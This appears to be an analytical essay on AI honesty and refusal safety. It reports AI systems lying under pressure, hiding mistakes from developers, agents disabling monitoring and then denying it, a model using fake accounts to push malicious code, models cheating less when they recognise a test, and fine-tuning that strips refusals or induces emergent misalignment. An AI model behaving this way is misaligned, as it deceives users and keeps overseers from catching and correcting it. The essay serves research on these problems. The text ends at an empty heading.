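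To lie under pressure, a model must have a belief and contradict it. For example, a model says a rate is 11.4% when asked a neutral question, but writes that it was 4.8% when a politician's office requests a press release celebrating a rate below 5%. Researchers find these lies by comparing the two answers. The victims are the readers of the press release. The same willingness to lie could contribute to a catastrophe if a company asked a model to write that a dangerous system had passed its safety tests.

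An agent can also conceal something without saying anything false. Suppose it is calculating the poverty rate from a set of files and accidentally deletes one. Without being asked to mislead anyone, it leaves the deletion out of its report so that the job will count as finished. To detect concealment, researchers compare what an agent did with what it disclosed, then change its incentive to hide what it did. Lynch and colleagues did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which mislabelled another model's transcripts far less often once they reversed the stated consequence of a truthful label. A model that had misread the transcripts would have mislabelled them about equally often either way. Concealment might cause a customer to lose a file, or it might keep a developer from noticing that it has lost control of a model.

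The person deceived may be neither the model's user nor its developer. In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. AISI (2026) reports that the model created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. The attempt caused no real-world harm, but if it had succeeded, the code could have spread to everyone who installed the software.

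### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

Many tests that developers call honesty tests mainly measure knowledge. A model that has learned more facts scores higher on them, even if it is just as likely to contradict those facts when it has a reason to. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure honesty separately from knowledge. MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether models lie under pressure.

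Each of its 1,500 examples starts from a proposition with a checkable answer, such as the poverty rate. The researchers first give the model a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to say something false, and record its statement, S. They then ask the model the question neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions on related details. If the neutral answers are consistent, they count as the model's belief, B. Another language model extracts a definite value from each answer so that a program can compare them. The model has lied if S differs from B, and it is inaccurate if B differs from the truth.

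For the poverty rate, the possible results include these:

| Neutral answer (B) | Answer under pressure (S) | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.4% | 11.4% | Yes | No |
| 11.4% | 4.8% | Yes | Yes |
| 15% | 15% | No | No |
| 15% | 11.4% | No | Yes |
| No consistent answer | 4.8% | No belief | Not counted |

Under MASK's definition, a model that believes a figure is 15% but says 11.4% under pressure has lied, even though 11.4% is correct. A model with no consistent belief can't lie, so MASK doesn't count it as dishonest when such a model confidently makes up an answer.

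*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists six forms of this pressure. Some prompts set up a situation where a well-known fact is inconvenient. Others give the model private facts in its system prompt and encourage it to tell the user something else. The rest ask it to stand by an earlier falsehood, make up statistics, continue a draft that contains false claims, or write disinformation. Ren and colleagues avoided silly or plainly fictional set-ups because a model might treat those as a game. They also excluded prompts that cite "new evidence", since a model could reasonably change its belief in response.

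They tested 30 models. Among the ten whose lie rates they list individually, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least, in 26.6% of examples, and Grok 2 lied most, in 63.0%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. No model in their main comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, with lies, evasions and missing beliefs making up the rest. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current ones lie. The relationship with scale may be more durable. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation tended to be more accurate but less honest, with rank correlations of 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty on a scale from −1 to 1.

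However, the second correlation may exaggerate the problem. Larger models more often give consistent answers to neutral questions, so they have more beliefs to contradict, while a small model that has no belief about a subject can't lie about it.

Two checks suggest that the benchmark detects lies. When the researchers asked GPT-4o a follow-up question designed to remove the pressure, its answers about whether it had lied matched their labels in 83.6% of cases. Human labels for a sample of 150 examples matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. Because the human and automatic labels differed in roughly one case in seven, a gap of a point or two between models means little.

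MASK's scoring also has limits that affect how a regulator could use it. It doesn't count evasion as lying, so a model that dodged every question would get a perfect honesty score. It excludes lies of omission too, although an agent can mislead a developer by leaving an action out of its report.

Many of MASK's pressure prompts request or encourage the falsehood. A model that writes a false press release is obeying the person who asked for it, whereas an agent that hides a mistake from its developer is acting against the developer's wishes. A model may therefore score high for lying on MASK partly because it fails to refuse such requests. A fix for one behaviour could even worsen the other. A model trained to follow instructions more strictly might report its work more faithfully to its developer, but also lie more readily to users when a business that deployed it asks it to.

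### OpenAI's agents and the shelved model

Two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026 show how hard it can be to classify a false statement outside a benchmark. On 3 October, an agent working on a repair turned off automatic alerts to the company's security team because it interpreted an earlier instruction about messages as covering the alerts. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that another agent had removed a program's connection to a monitoring system while converting the program to a new form. According to ABC News, both agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. The second agent told its user that it had not removed the monitor.

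Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) reports that both incidents happened during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI did not rate them among its most severe. The user who received the false denial was therefore presumably an OpenAI employee, so misleading the user and misleading the developer were the same act. If a customer's agent had removed a similar monitor from the customer's own software and denied it, the customer would have had an ordinary complaint about a faulty product.

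The agent may have lost track of its earlier action and made an honest error, or it may have given a reassuring answer without consulting any record of what it did. It may also have represented the removal correctly and hidden it. One test, suggested by MASK's method, is to rerun the agent from the same point and ask neutrally, several times, whether the monitor is still connected. If it consistently says no to the neutral question but yes when the user seems worried, the original denial was probably a lie.

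OpenAI has said that the behaviour might be an example of "benign" over-persistence but that it has no satisfying explanation yet. Persistence can explain the removal, since the agent was trying to make the new program match a reference version. It explains the denial less well, unless the agent treated admitting the removal as another obstacle to finishing. OpenAI is developing evaluations of whether its models tend to evade monitoring, and these will need to score what a model does separately from what it later says about it.

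By then OpenAI had shelved a model over similar problems. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, for complex work with less human help. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of OpenAI's standards, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reports that it did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*, adds that the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers.

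This decision is consistent with the commitment OpenAI made, after withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in 2025, to treat deception as a reason to stop a launch. It also protected both OpenAI's researchers and Codex customers, who would have relied on the model's reports of its work just as the researchers did. Two kinds of misconduct worsened in the same model, but this is only weak evidence of a common cause because developers change many things between versions.

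### When models recognise a test

Decisions like this one rely on tests, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, June 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for example, wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was probably fictional.

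Anthropic looks for this awareness in a model's internal activity as well as in its words. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews transcripts of automated audits, and a judge model then scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for whether the audited model treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. For Claude Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts scored 6 or higher, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour. The 43% figure doesn't separate choices that awareness may have made more careful from those it may have made more reckless because the model assumed that nothing real was at stake.

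A small experiment on a sibling model suggests how large the effect might be. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment built to tempt it to cheat, and it cheated in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the results very tentative, since they come from a couple of days' work and the main comparison uses one environment.

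An effect of that size could make a test badly misleading. If a model cheats 7% of the time when it recognises a test and 34% of the time when it doesn't, and it recognises 80% of tests, the tests will show a cheating rate of about 12% (0.8 × 7% + 0.2 × 34%). The rate in real use would be 34%, provided the model never mistook real work for a test. These numbers are only illustrative, but low cheating rates in tests are hard to interpret for a model that recognises many of them.

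Recognizing an evaluation can also make a model look worse than it is. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use. During long tasks, the agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six models made acceptable decisions less often in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a mistaken belief about the evaluation's purpose.

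The researchers then changed what they told the agents. Telling them only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them the evaluation's true objective raised the success rate substantially, and telling them a false one lowered it. An agent that thinks a test measures resourcefulness, for instance, might push past a restriction it would respect in ordinary work. The line that changed Fable 5.2's conduct also mentioned what the benchmark measured, so we can't tell from that experiment whether the model responded to being in a test or to learning the test's purpose.

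A model's statements about being in a test may be unreliable. After the attack on the software maintainer, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people, so an honest error about the setting can't explain those attacks. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons that the scenario is fake.

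Developers therefore also need to monitor models in real use, usually by having one AI system read another's actions and written reasoning. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which draws on the institute's pre-release model tests, reports that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. If a model's reasoning contains convenient but invalid excuses, a monitor that accepts them could miss both a false report to a customer and an attempt to evade the developer.

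### Does training for honesty carry over?

Honesty in one setting might not spread to another, because graders may catch some kinds of lies more often than others. Suppose that during training a false claim scores 1 if the grader misses it and −3 if the grader catches it, while an honest admission of failure scores 0. If the grader catches a fraction p of false claims, lying scores (1 − p) − 3p, or 1 − 4p, on average, so training rewards lying whenever the grader catches fewer than a quarter of the lies. Graders can look up facts, so they might catch 60% of false statements about history or medicine, giving those lies an average score of −1.4. False reports about a long piece of work are harder to check. If graders catch only 10% of those, they score 0.6 on average. The same training would then discourage lies about facts while encouraging lies about work.

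On this account, the risk of being misled depends on whether someone can check the claim, so a customer and a developer who receive the same unchecked report are equally at risk. Fable 5.2, for example, misdescribed its own solutions, stating numbers slightly different from those in its code. The descriptions were so convincing that peralice at first suspected the automatic graders had wrongly marked the solutions as cheating. A customer would probably have believed them too. The relevant distinction would then be between stating facts and reporting on work, rather than between users and developers.

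Other evidence suggests that honesty is partly a general trait. Ren and colleagues tried two broad interventions on Llama 2, an old family of small models. The simpler one, an instruction to be honest and truthful placed before the existing system prompt, raised the honesty score by 12.2 points in the 7-billion-parameter version and 8.8 in the 13-billion one. The second compared the model's activations under honest and dishonest prompts, then trained small additions to the network that pushed its activations towards the honest pattern. That raised the scores by 6.6 and 13.1 points. The models still lied often after either intervention, but neither was specific to one form of pressure, so the gains suggest that different lies have something in common.

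They also asked models to choose between imagined outcomes, such as admitting a costly mistake to a manager and hiding a product defect from a client. Models whose choices placed more value on honesty tended to lie less on MASK. The correlation was about 0.5 when the researchers included examples on which a model had no consistent belief. This connects honesty towards a superior with honesty towards the public, but only in hypothetical choices. A company that cares about honesty may also train for both kinds, which would produce the correlation even if they had separate mechanisms.

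The evidence that behaviour depends on the situation is stronger where researchers changed the situation directly. Mythos Preview's labels depended on what a truthful answer would lead to, and Fable 5.2's cheating depended on one line in the prompt. Mythos 5 could give the right answer about harm to real people and still act as though it were false, so training a model to answer truthfully may not make it act on its answers. Anthropic's earlier reward-hacking experiment comes closest to testing whether good conduct transfers from chat to agentic work. Ordinary safety training made the model behave well in conversation but left it misaligned in programming tasks. That training covered much more than honesty, but the result shows that good conduct towards chat users can fail to carry over.

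In OpenAI's reward-hacking experiment on o3-mini, by contrast, both deception and oversight sabotage became more common after the model learned to cheat on coding tasks, which suggests that bad training can worsen several forms of dishonesty together. Good training might not reduce them all, though, because a model can learn to be honest only where graders usually catch dishonesty.

None of these experiments trains a model to be honest with users and then measures its honesty with developers, or does the reverse. A direct test would need both directions, since the results could differ. Researchers could then divide the fall in lying in the untrained setting by the fall in the trained one. If training a model to be honest with users cut its lies to them from 40% to 10% and its false reports to developers from 40% to 34%, the ratio would be 6/30, or 0.2. A ratio near 1 would support the idea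 that honesty is a single trait, while one near 0 would support separate habits. Researchers would also need a comparison model trained for the same length of time on something unrelated, in case any further training reduces lying.

Even this design could give misleading results if the model can recognize tests. A model trained to be honest in evaluations might learn to be honest only when a situation resembles an evaluation, and its honesty would then appear to carry over to every new test. To rule this out, researchers would have to check the model's reports against its logs in ordinary work, where users and developers rely on those reports.

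## Do weak refusals expose people to both self-harm and weapons?

An honest model can still do harm if it gives accurate information to someone who means to hurt themselves or others, so developers train models to refuse some requests. The same model may have to refuse to help a teenager plan a suicide or a terrorist make a pathogen. A general weakness in its refusals could contribute to either harm. How likely that is depends on how much the two refusals have in common inside the model and on the developer's other protections.

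### How a model learns to refuse

Developers teach a model to refuse harmful requests by training it on conversations in which an assistant declines them, then rewarding refusals during preference training. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda et al., 2024) found that this training mostly changed the first few words of an answer in the chat models of the time. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to 330 harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers made the version of Llama 2 without safety training begin its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%, since text that opens with an apology usually continues as a refusal.

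A rough calculation suggests why training might change only the opening of a response. If training made the untrained model open with that apology 96% of the time and changed nothing else, harmful answers would fall to about 0.96 × 2.1% + 0.04 × 68.6%, or 4.8%. The model can therefore get nearly all the reward for refusing by learning a few opening words. Qi and colleagues compare this shortcut to reward hacking. They add that training rarely corrects it, because people don't write examples in which an assistant starts a harmful answer, then stops and refuses.

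Newer training methods can make models suppress unsafe text later into an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a staged training method with a standard one on three models, measuring how strongly each suppressed unsafe text at every point in an answer. Between the 20th and 100th word fragments, where the effect of older training had usually faded, average suppression was 3.3 with the standard method and 9.0 with the staged one. Shallow refusals therefore seem to come from particular training methods rather than from an unavoidable property of language models.

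### One refusal mechanism or several?

If all refusals depended on a single mechanism, damaging it would weaken refusals of both self-harm and weapons requests. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) supported that view by finding one direction in each model's activations that controlled refusal. Suppressing this direction made models answer harmful requests they normally refused, and strengthening it made them refuse harmless ones.

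*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) later identified several refusal directions, some of which still worked normally when the researchers changed others. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) compared two categories of refusal in Google's Gemma-2-9B and found their directions about 75 degrees apart, so moving the model one unit along one direction moves it only about a quarter of a unit along the other. A fault in one category might therefore leave the other mostly intact. The paper recommends that safety tests report results for each category, because a good score in one may overstate how safe the model is in another.

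*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three small models, from refusals of hate speech and help with crime to refusals of questions too vague to answer. The directions for these kinds were related but clearly different, with most pairs having cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Yet strengthening almost any of them made the model refuse more of everything. At full strength, the direction for crime made Gemma refuse every prompt in the test, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model worded its refusals. One direction led it to stress that it wasn't human, and others led it to moralise or add professional disclaimers.

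Joad and colleagues attribute this to a core of internal features shared by many kinds of refusal, plus specialised features for particular subjects and styles. A component drawn from all 11 kinds accounted for 70% to 87% of the models' refusals of harmful requests, while most components drawn from a single kind accounted for far less. This is good evidence for a largely shared mechanism in small models. None of the 11 kinds was devoted to self-harm or weapons, so applying the result to them is an inference. Researchers could check it by measuring the refusal directions for self-harm and weapons in a large current model and testing how much changing one affects refusals on the other subject.

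### Recognising harm without refusing

A model may also answer a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does and answers anyway. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues examined a model's activations at two points in the prompt. At the end of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests were similar whether or not the model went on to refuse them. At the end of the whole prompt, just before the answer, the activations for requests the model refused were similar whether or not the requests were harmful.

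To test whether these patterns played different roles, the researchers added a question to harmless requests, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the model along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing it along the refusal direction usually left the answer at "No", although the same push made the model refuse the request without the added question. So a model can refuse a request it represents as harmless or comply with one it represents as harmful. Retraining models to comply barely changed how they represented harm.

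*HARC* (2026) found the same separation and introduced a training method that ties the two directions together, so that the model is more likely to refuse a request it represents as harmful. This improved safety without reducing the models' general capabilities. This kind of training might help with both self-harm and weapons if the model detects the harm in both. Detecting it is harder with self-harm, where the danger often depends on who is asking and what they said earlier.

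### Long conversations

Even a constant failure rate is a problem in long conversations. If a model gives an unsafe answer to 1% of risky messages, independently each time, the chance of at least one unsafe answer in 100 such messages is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The rate itself can also rise, according to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), which said that ChatGPT's safeguards were less reliable in long interactions, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its rules. OpenAI also reported that its classifiers had failed to block some content they should have blocked, usually because they underestimated its severity.

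Moore and colleagues also found that models discouraged harm slightly less often in longer delusional conversations. OpenAI has since reported that an updated GPT-5's answers about suicide met the company's standards 91% of the time, up from 77%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. For answers about emotional dependence, the rate rose from 50% to 97%. OpenAI also reported that the model was more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations.

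OpenAI later updated ChatGPT to better recognize warning signs that build up gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about serious risks in earlier chats that ChatGPT can use in later ones. OpenAI also trained the model to interpret an ordinary request in light of what came before it. In long single conversations, safe responses improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. The figures come from OpenAI's own simulated conversations, so they are moderate evidence of improvement but weak evidence of how often ChatGPT still fails.

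### Raine v. OpenAI

On the day OpenAI published its August statement, Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from his family. They also allege that it gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his parents.

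The Raines argue that ChatGPT is a defective product. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that this theory depends on whether the chatbot was as safe as an ordinary customer would expect. According to IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*, the family attributes the death to "deliberate design choices" in the release of GPT-4o, while OpenAI blames misuse of the chatbot. OpenAI also denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in a November 2025 filing that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown serious risk factors for several years before using it.

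Both sides' accounts of the chatbot's behaviour could be accurate. A model that redirects someone 100 times but gives harmful help on a few other occasions has a weak refusal because it is unreliable. The 100 referrals are better evidence that the training usually worked than that it worked when it mattered. They also don't settle causation, which is a separate question for the court.

The court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) included Raine in the coordinated suits against OpenAI. Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the suits in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported 33 suits by 1 December. It also reported OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service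 rather than a product, which would put it outside product-liability law. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported the same day that the families did not yet know whether the law could hold the company responsible.

One of the newer lawsuits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old Lebanese boy. It alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services after he expressed suicidal thoughts, and that it later helped him schedule social media posts to appear after his death. Most requests to schedule posts are harmless. If the allegation is true, a filter that checked only that request could easily have missed the danger, but a model that used the earlier messages as context should have detected it.

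Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) describe in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims that its products were safe, and their examples include products helping with suicide and violence or failing to discourage them. The same complaints cite the agents that hacked Hugging Face, and Iowa added a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. These consumer-protection cases cover both conduct that frontier laws address and conduct that they leave out.

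### The cost of refusing too much

A developer could reduce weak refusals by making a model refuse more often, but this causes problems in both areas. A model that ends every conversation about suicide may fail someone who was looking for help, and it is useless to a nurse or a worried parent. Refusing every question about pathogens obstructs vaccine research. In experiments by Joad and colleagues, strengthening refusal also made models reject harmless prompts.

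OpenAI tries to avoid the choice with "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to help as far as it safely can, for example by giving a general answer instead of a detailed one. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a model's own representation of harm as a filter. On one difficult set of harmful prompts, their filter classified 75% correctly when used with Qwen2, while Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate safety model, classified 17.8% correctly. The filter was also good at spotting harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused.

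False refusals matter most for a filter that screens everyone. Suppose one exchange in 10,000 seeks help with a weapon. A filter that wrongly blocks 0.38% of harmless exchanges will then block about 38 of them for each dangerous one, even if it never misses a dangerous request. At 0.05%, it will block about five. Anthropic reports these two rates for successive versions of its weapons filters.

### Dedicated safeguards against weapons

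Anthropic trains Claude to refuse requests for help in producing biological or chemical weapons, and also uses separate filters for such requests, which it introduced in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The company wrote a set of rules, called a constitution, that allows help with college chemistry homework, for example, but not with making the most tightly controlled chemicals. It used the rules to generate artificial examples and trained the filters on those examples.

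Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that, in tests, 86% of prompts designed to defeat the model's refusals succeeded without the filters and 4.4% succeeded with them. But the filters also increased compute use by 23.7% and refused more harmless queries. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which describes their successor, acknowledges that these drawbacks made the first system less practical to deploy.

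The newer system works in two stages. A probe that needs little compute reads activations Claude has already computed and flags suspicious exchanges. Only those go to a more powerful classifier, which considers the request and the answer together. For example, if the second stage used a quarter as much compute as running Claude and received 2% of exchanges, it would add only 0.5% to the total compute. Anthropic reports that the whole system adds about 1%. During a month of real use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the system refused 0.05% of harmless queries.

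People hired or invited to attack the newer system spent more than 1,700 hours on it and made 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak, which is a single approach that defeats the protections across many requests. This is strong evidence that the filters stop most attempts, but weaker evidence that they would stop a patient, well-funded attacker. Anthropic says that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences. A single successful attempt to get help with weapons could be enough for a disaster, whereas the harm from failures in self-harm conversations grows with the number of people affected.

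Filters that examine one exchange at a time can also miss a plan spread over weeks. Monitoring an account can reveal the pattern and let a company ban the user. For example, when a user appears to be planning to hurt others, OpenAI sends the conversation to human reviewers, who may contact the police if the threat is imminent. Restricting access goes further by keeping a dangerous ability away from most people, as Anthropic did with Mythos.

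### Shared refusals, separate safeguards

The protections against self-harm and weapons thus overlap in the model, but the safeguards outside it differ. ChatGPT's safety summaries cover suicide, self-harm and harm to others, while OpenAI says only that it may explore similar methods for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced parental controls and a plan to send sensitive conversations to models that reason for longer, neither of which was a weapons safeguard. Anthropic's constitutional classifiers would not stop a chatbot from encouraging a suicidal teenager unless the company wrote rules and trained filters for that purpose.

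A simple model shows what follows. Suppose a company filters requests about weapons but not about self-harm, and its filter misses 5% of the dangerous answers that the model's refusals fail to prevent. That is close to the ratio of 4.4% to 86% in Anthropic's first tests. Now suppose an update makes the model's refusals fail twice as often on risky requests in both areas:

| | Refusal fails | Filter misses | Harmful answer reaches the user |
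|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, before the update | 10% | No filter | 10% |
| Self-harm, after the update | 20% | No filter | 20% |
| Weapons, before the update | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Weapons, after the update | 20% | 5% | 1% |

Users would notice the change in self-harm answers long before anyone noticed it in weapons answers, even though the same fault in the model causes both. A rise in complaints about self-harm answers would therefore be a reason to retest weapons refusals with the filter switched off, but it would not show that the public could now get help with a weapon. The arithmetic is also optimistic, because it assumes that a request that defeats the refusal is no more likely than others to defeat the filter. This is doubtful when the filter partly relies on the model's own activations.

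Real updates may also affect self-harm and weapons refusals unequally. OpenAI's training raised its scores on suicide and emotional dependence by very different amounts, which suggests that a developer's choice of training examples still matters even if refusals share an underlying mechanism. The self-harm figures here come mostly from OpenAI and the weapons figures from Anthropic, so they can't show that any one company protects people better against one harm than the other.

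### Models that anyone can download

The separation largely disappears with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for others to run. A filter is usually a separate program, so whoever runs the model can leave it out. The developer also can't ban an account or call in a human reviewer when the model runs on someone else's computer. The model's own refusals are then the main protection against both kinds of harm, and they are fragile. Qi and colleagues found that very brief retraining raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%.

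That model dates from 2023, and deeper refusal training may have made newer models more robust. Qi and colleagues also developed a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals by limiting how much the opening words of a response can change. It would help a business adapt a model safely, but someone who wants to remove the refusals has no reason to use it. Earlier research found that retraining on entirely harmless material can also weaken refusals, so a company that adapts an open model for its customers could make it less safe on both suicide and weapons without intending to.

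Even then, the risks may differ. Any fluent model can produce encouragement that harms someone in crisis, but a small model may lack the knowledge needed to help with a pathogen. A developer could also leave the most dangerous biology out of the training data, which would reduce the weapons risk but not the self-harm risk. If an open model does have the knowledge, its failure to refuse requests about self-harm is much more direct evidence of weapons risk than the same failure in a model behind Anthropic's filters.

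## Do the failures have a common source inside the model?

Brief retraining can remove a model's refusals and change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 conversations in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw. Afterwards the model praised dictators and recommended crimes when people asked about other subjects. The researchers called this emergent misalignment in work later published in *Nature*. If training on insecure code can cause harmful behaviour on other subjects, the failures behind everyday and catastrophic harms may have a common source.

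### What the insecure code taught

The size of the effect depended on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had selected, but only 6% were on a set of 48 that they had fixed in advance.

Betley and colleagues also trained a control model on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted it for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. Both models learned to write insecure code, so that alone can't explain the effect. The difference was what the code implied about the assistant, which gave an unsuspecting user a dangerous program in the original data but gave a teacher the code they had asked for in the control. Inoculation prompting relies on the same contrast by telling a model that cheating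 is allowed.

The control's effect may be less robust than the original result suggests. When Nadaf repeated the comparison on Qwen2.5-14B, a much smaller model, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned after training on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the educational version. The first training step pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers when the code had no educational purpose, but that difference did not appear in the trained models' answers.

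Emergent misalignment also differs from a loss of refusals. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* tested a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. This model gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, in a few narrow areas. About half of those answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked an ordinary question about a problem in their life. Without refusal training, then, the model was dangerous but showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on bad advice made it broadly misaligned, and the ordinary GPT-4o became about as misaligned after the same fine-tuning, so its refusal training did not protect it.

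The two faults can still be connected. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues trained models to stop refusing requests in particular areas, including cybersecurity, and found that this could also produce emergent misalignment, in which models misbehave outside the areas they were trained on.

### OpenAI's search for the source

To find out what had changed inside the model, OpenAI's researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This second network approximates the model's activations at each point in the text as a constant plus a weighted sum of fixed directions, called features, from a very large dictionary. Each weight is the strength of that feature. Nearly all the strengths are zero at any one point, so researchers can often work out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it.

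The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features. The researchers asked the model the same 44 questions before and after fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 features whose average strength had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one, adding a multiple of its direction to the activations as the model wrote. Ten features stood out because adding them made the original model misaligned and subtracting them made the fine-tuned models behave better.

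The most powerful of the ten features, which the researchers named "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters and to prompts that try to get past a model's refusals by giving it a character to play. Several of the others respond to sarcasm and satire. Across the advice and code datasets the researchers examined, the rise in the toxic persona feature separated every misaligned model from every aligned one.

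Their explanation is that the model learned to imitate many characters from its pretraining text, some of them wicked. Strengthening such a character makes bad code or bad advice more likely, so fine-tuning on either strengthens the character, along with its other habits. The same thing happened when they used reinforcement learning to reward bad answers, which supports the explanation because a single score conveys far less about a character than thousands of written examples do.

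The features also connect some of the four failures. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tests. The model scored zero on the test for broad misalignment, but its toxic persona feature was more active than in a comparison model. When they strengthened this feature in the original GPT-4o, the model sabotaged oversight and invented facts more often, but it was no more likely to answer confidently when it lacked the tools to find the answer. Strengthening either a feature for deception or one for descriptions of crimes increased all three behaviours.

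This is direct evidence that the same internal change can affect both an everyday fault, inventing facts, and a potentially catastrophic one, sabotaging oversight. It is weaker evidence that the change ordinarily causes them, because steering can push activations further than normal use does. The features also had different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas strengthening one of the sarcasm features did cause errors.

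### How few examples undo it

Retraining GPT-4o on about 120 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. A similar amount of correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced it to 0.5%. But after longer retraining, the model given health advice was still more likely to write insecure code, the original fault, than the model given secure code. A developer who tested only for malicious answers could therefore release a model that still endangers its users' software.

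The repair may also be less complete than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples reversed misalignment almost at once, but then traced much of this effect to differences in answer length in the training data. When the lengths were matched, models could switch back and forth between misaligned and aligned as training continued. *Conditional misalignment* found that some fixes, including later training on helpful, harmless and honest answers, can leave bad behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present.

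### Persona vectors

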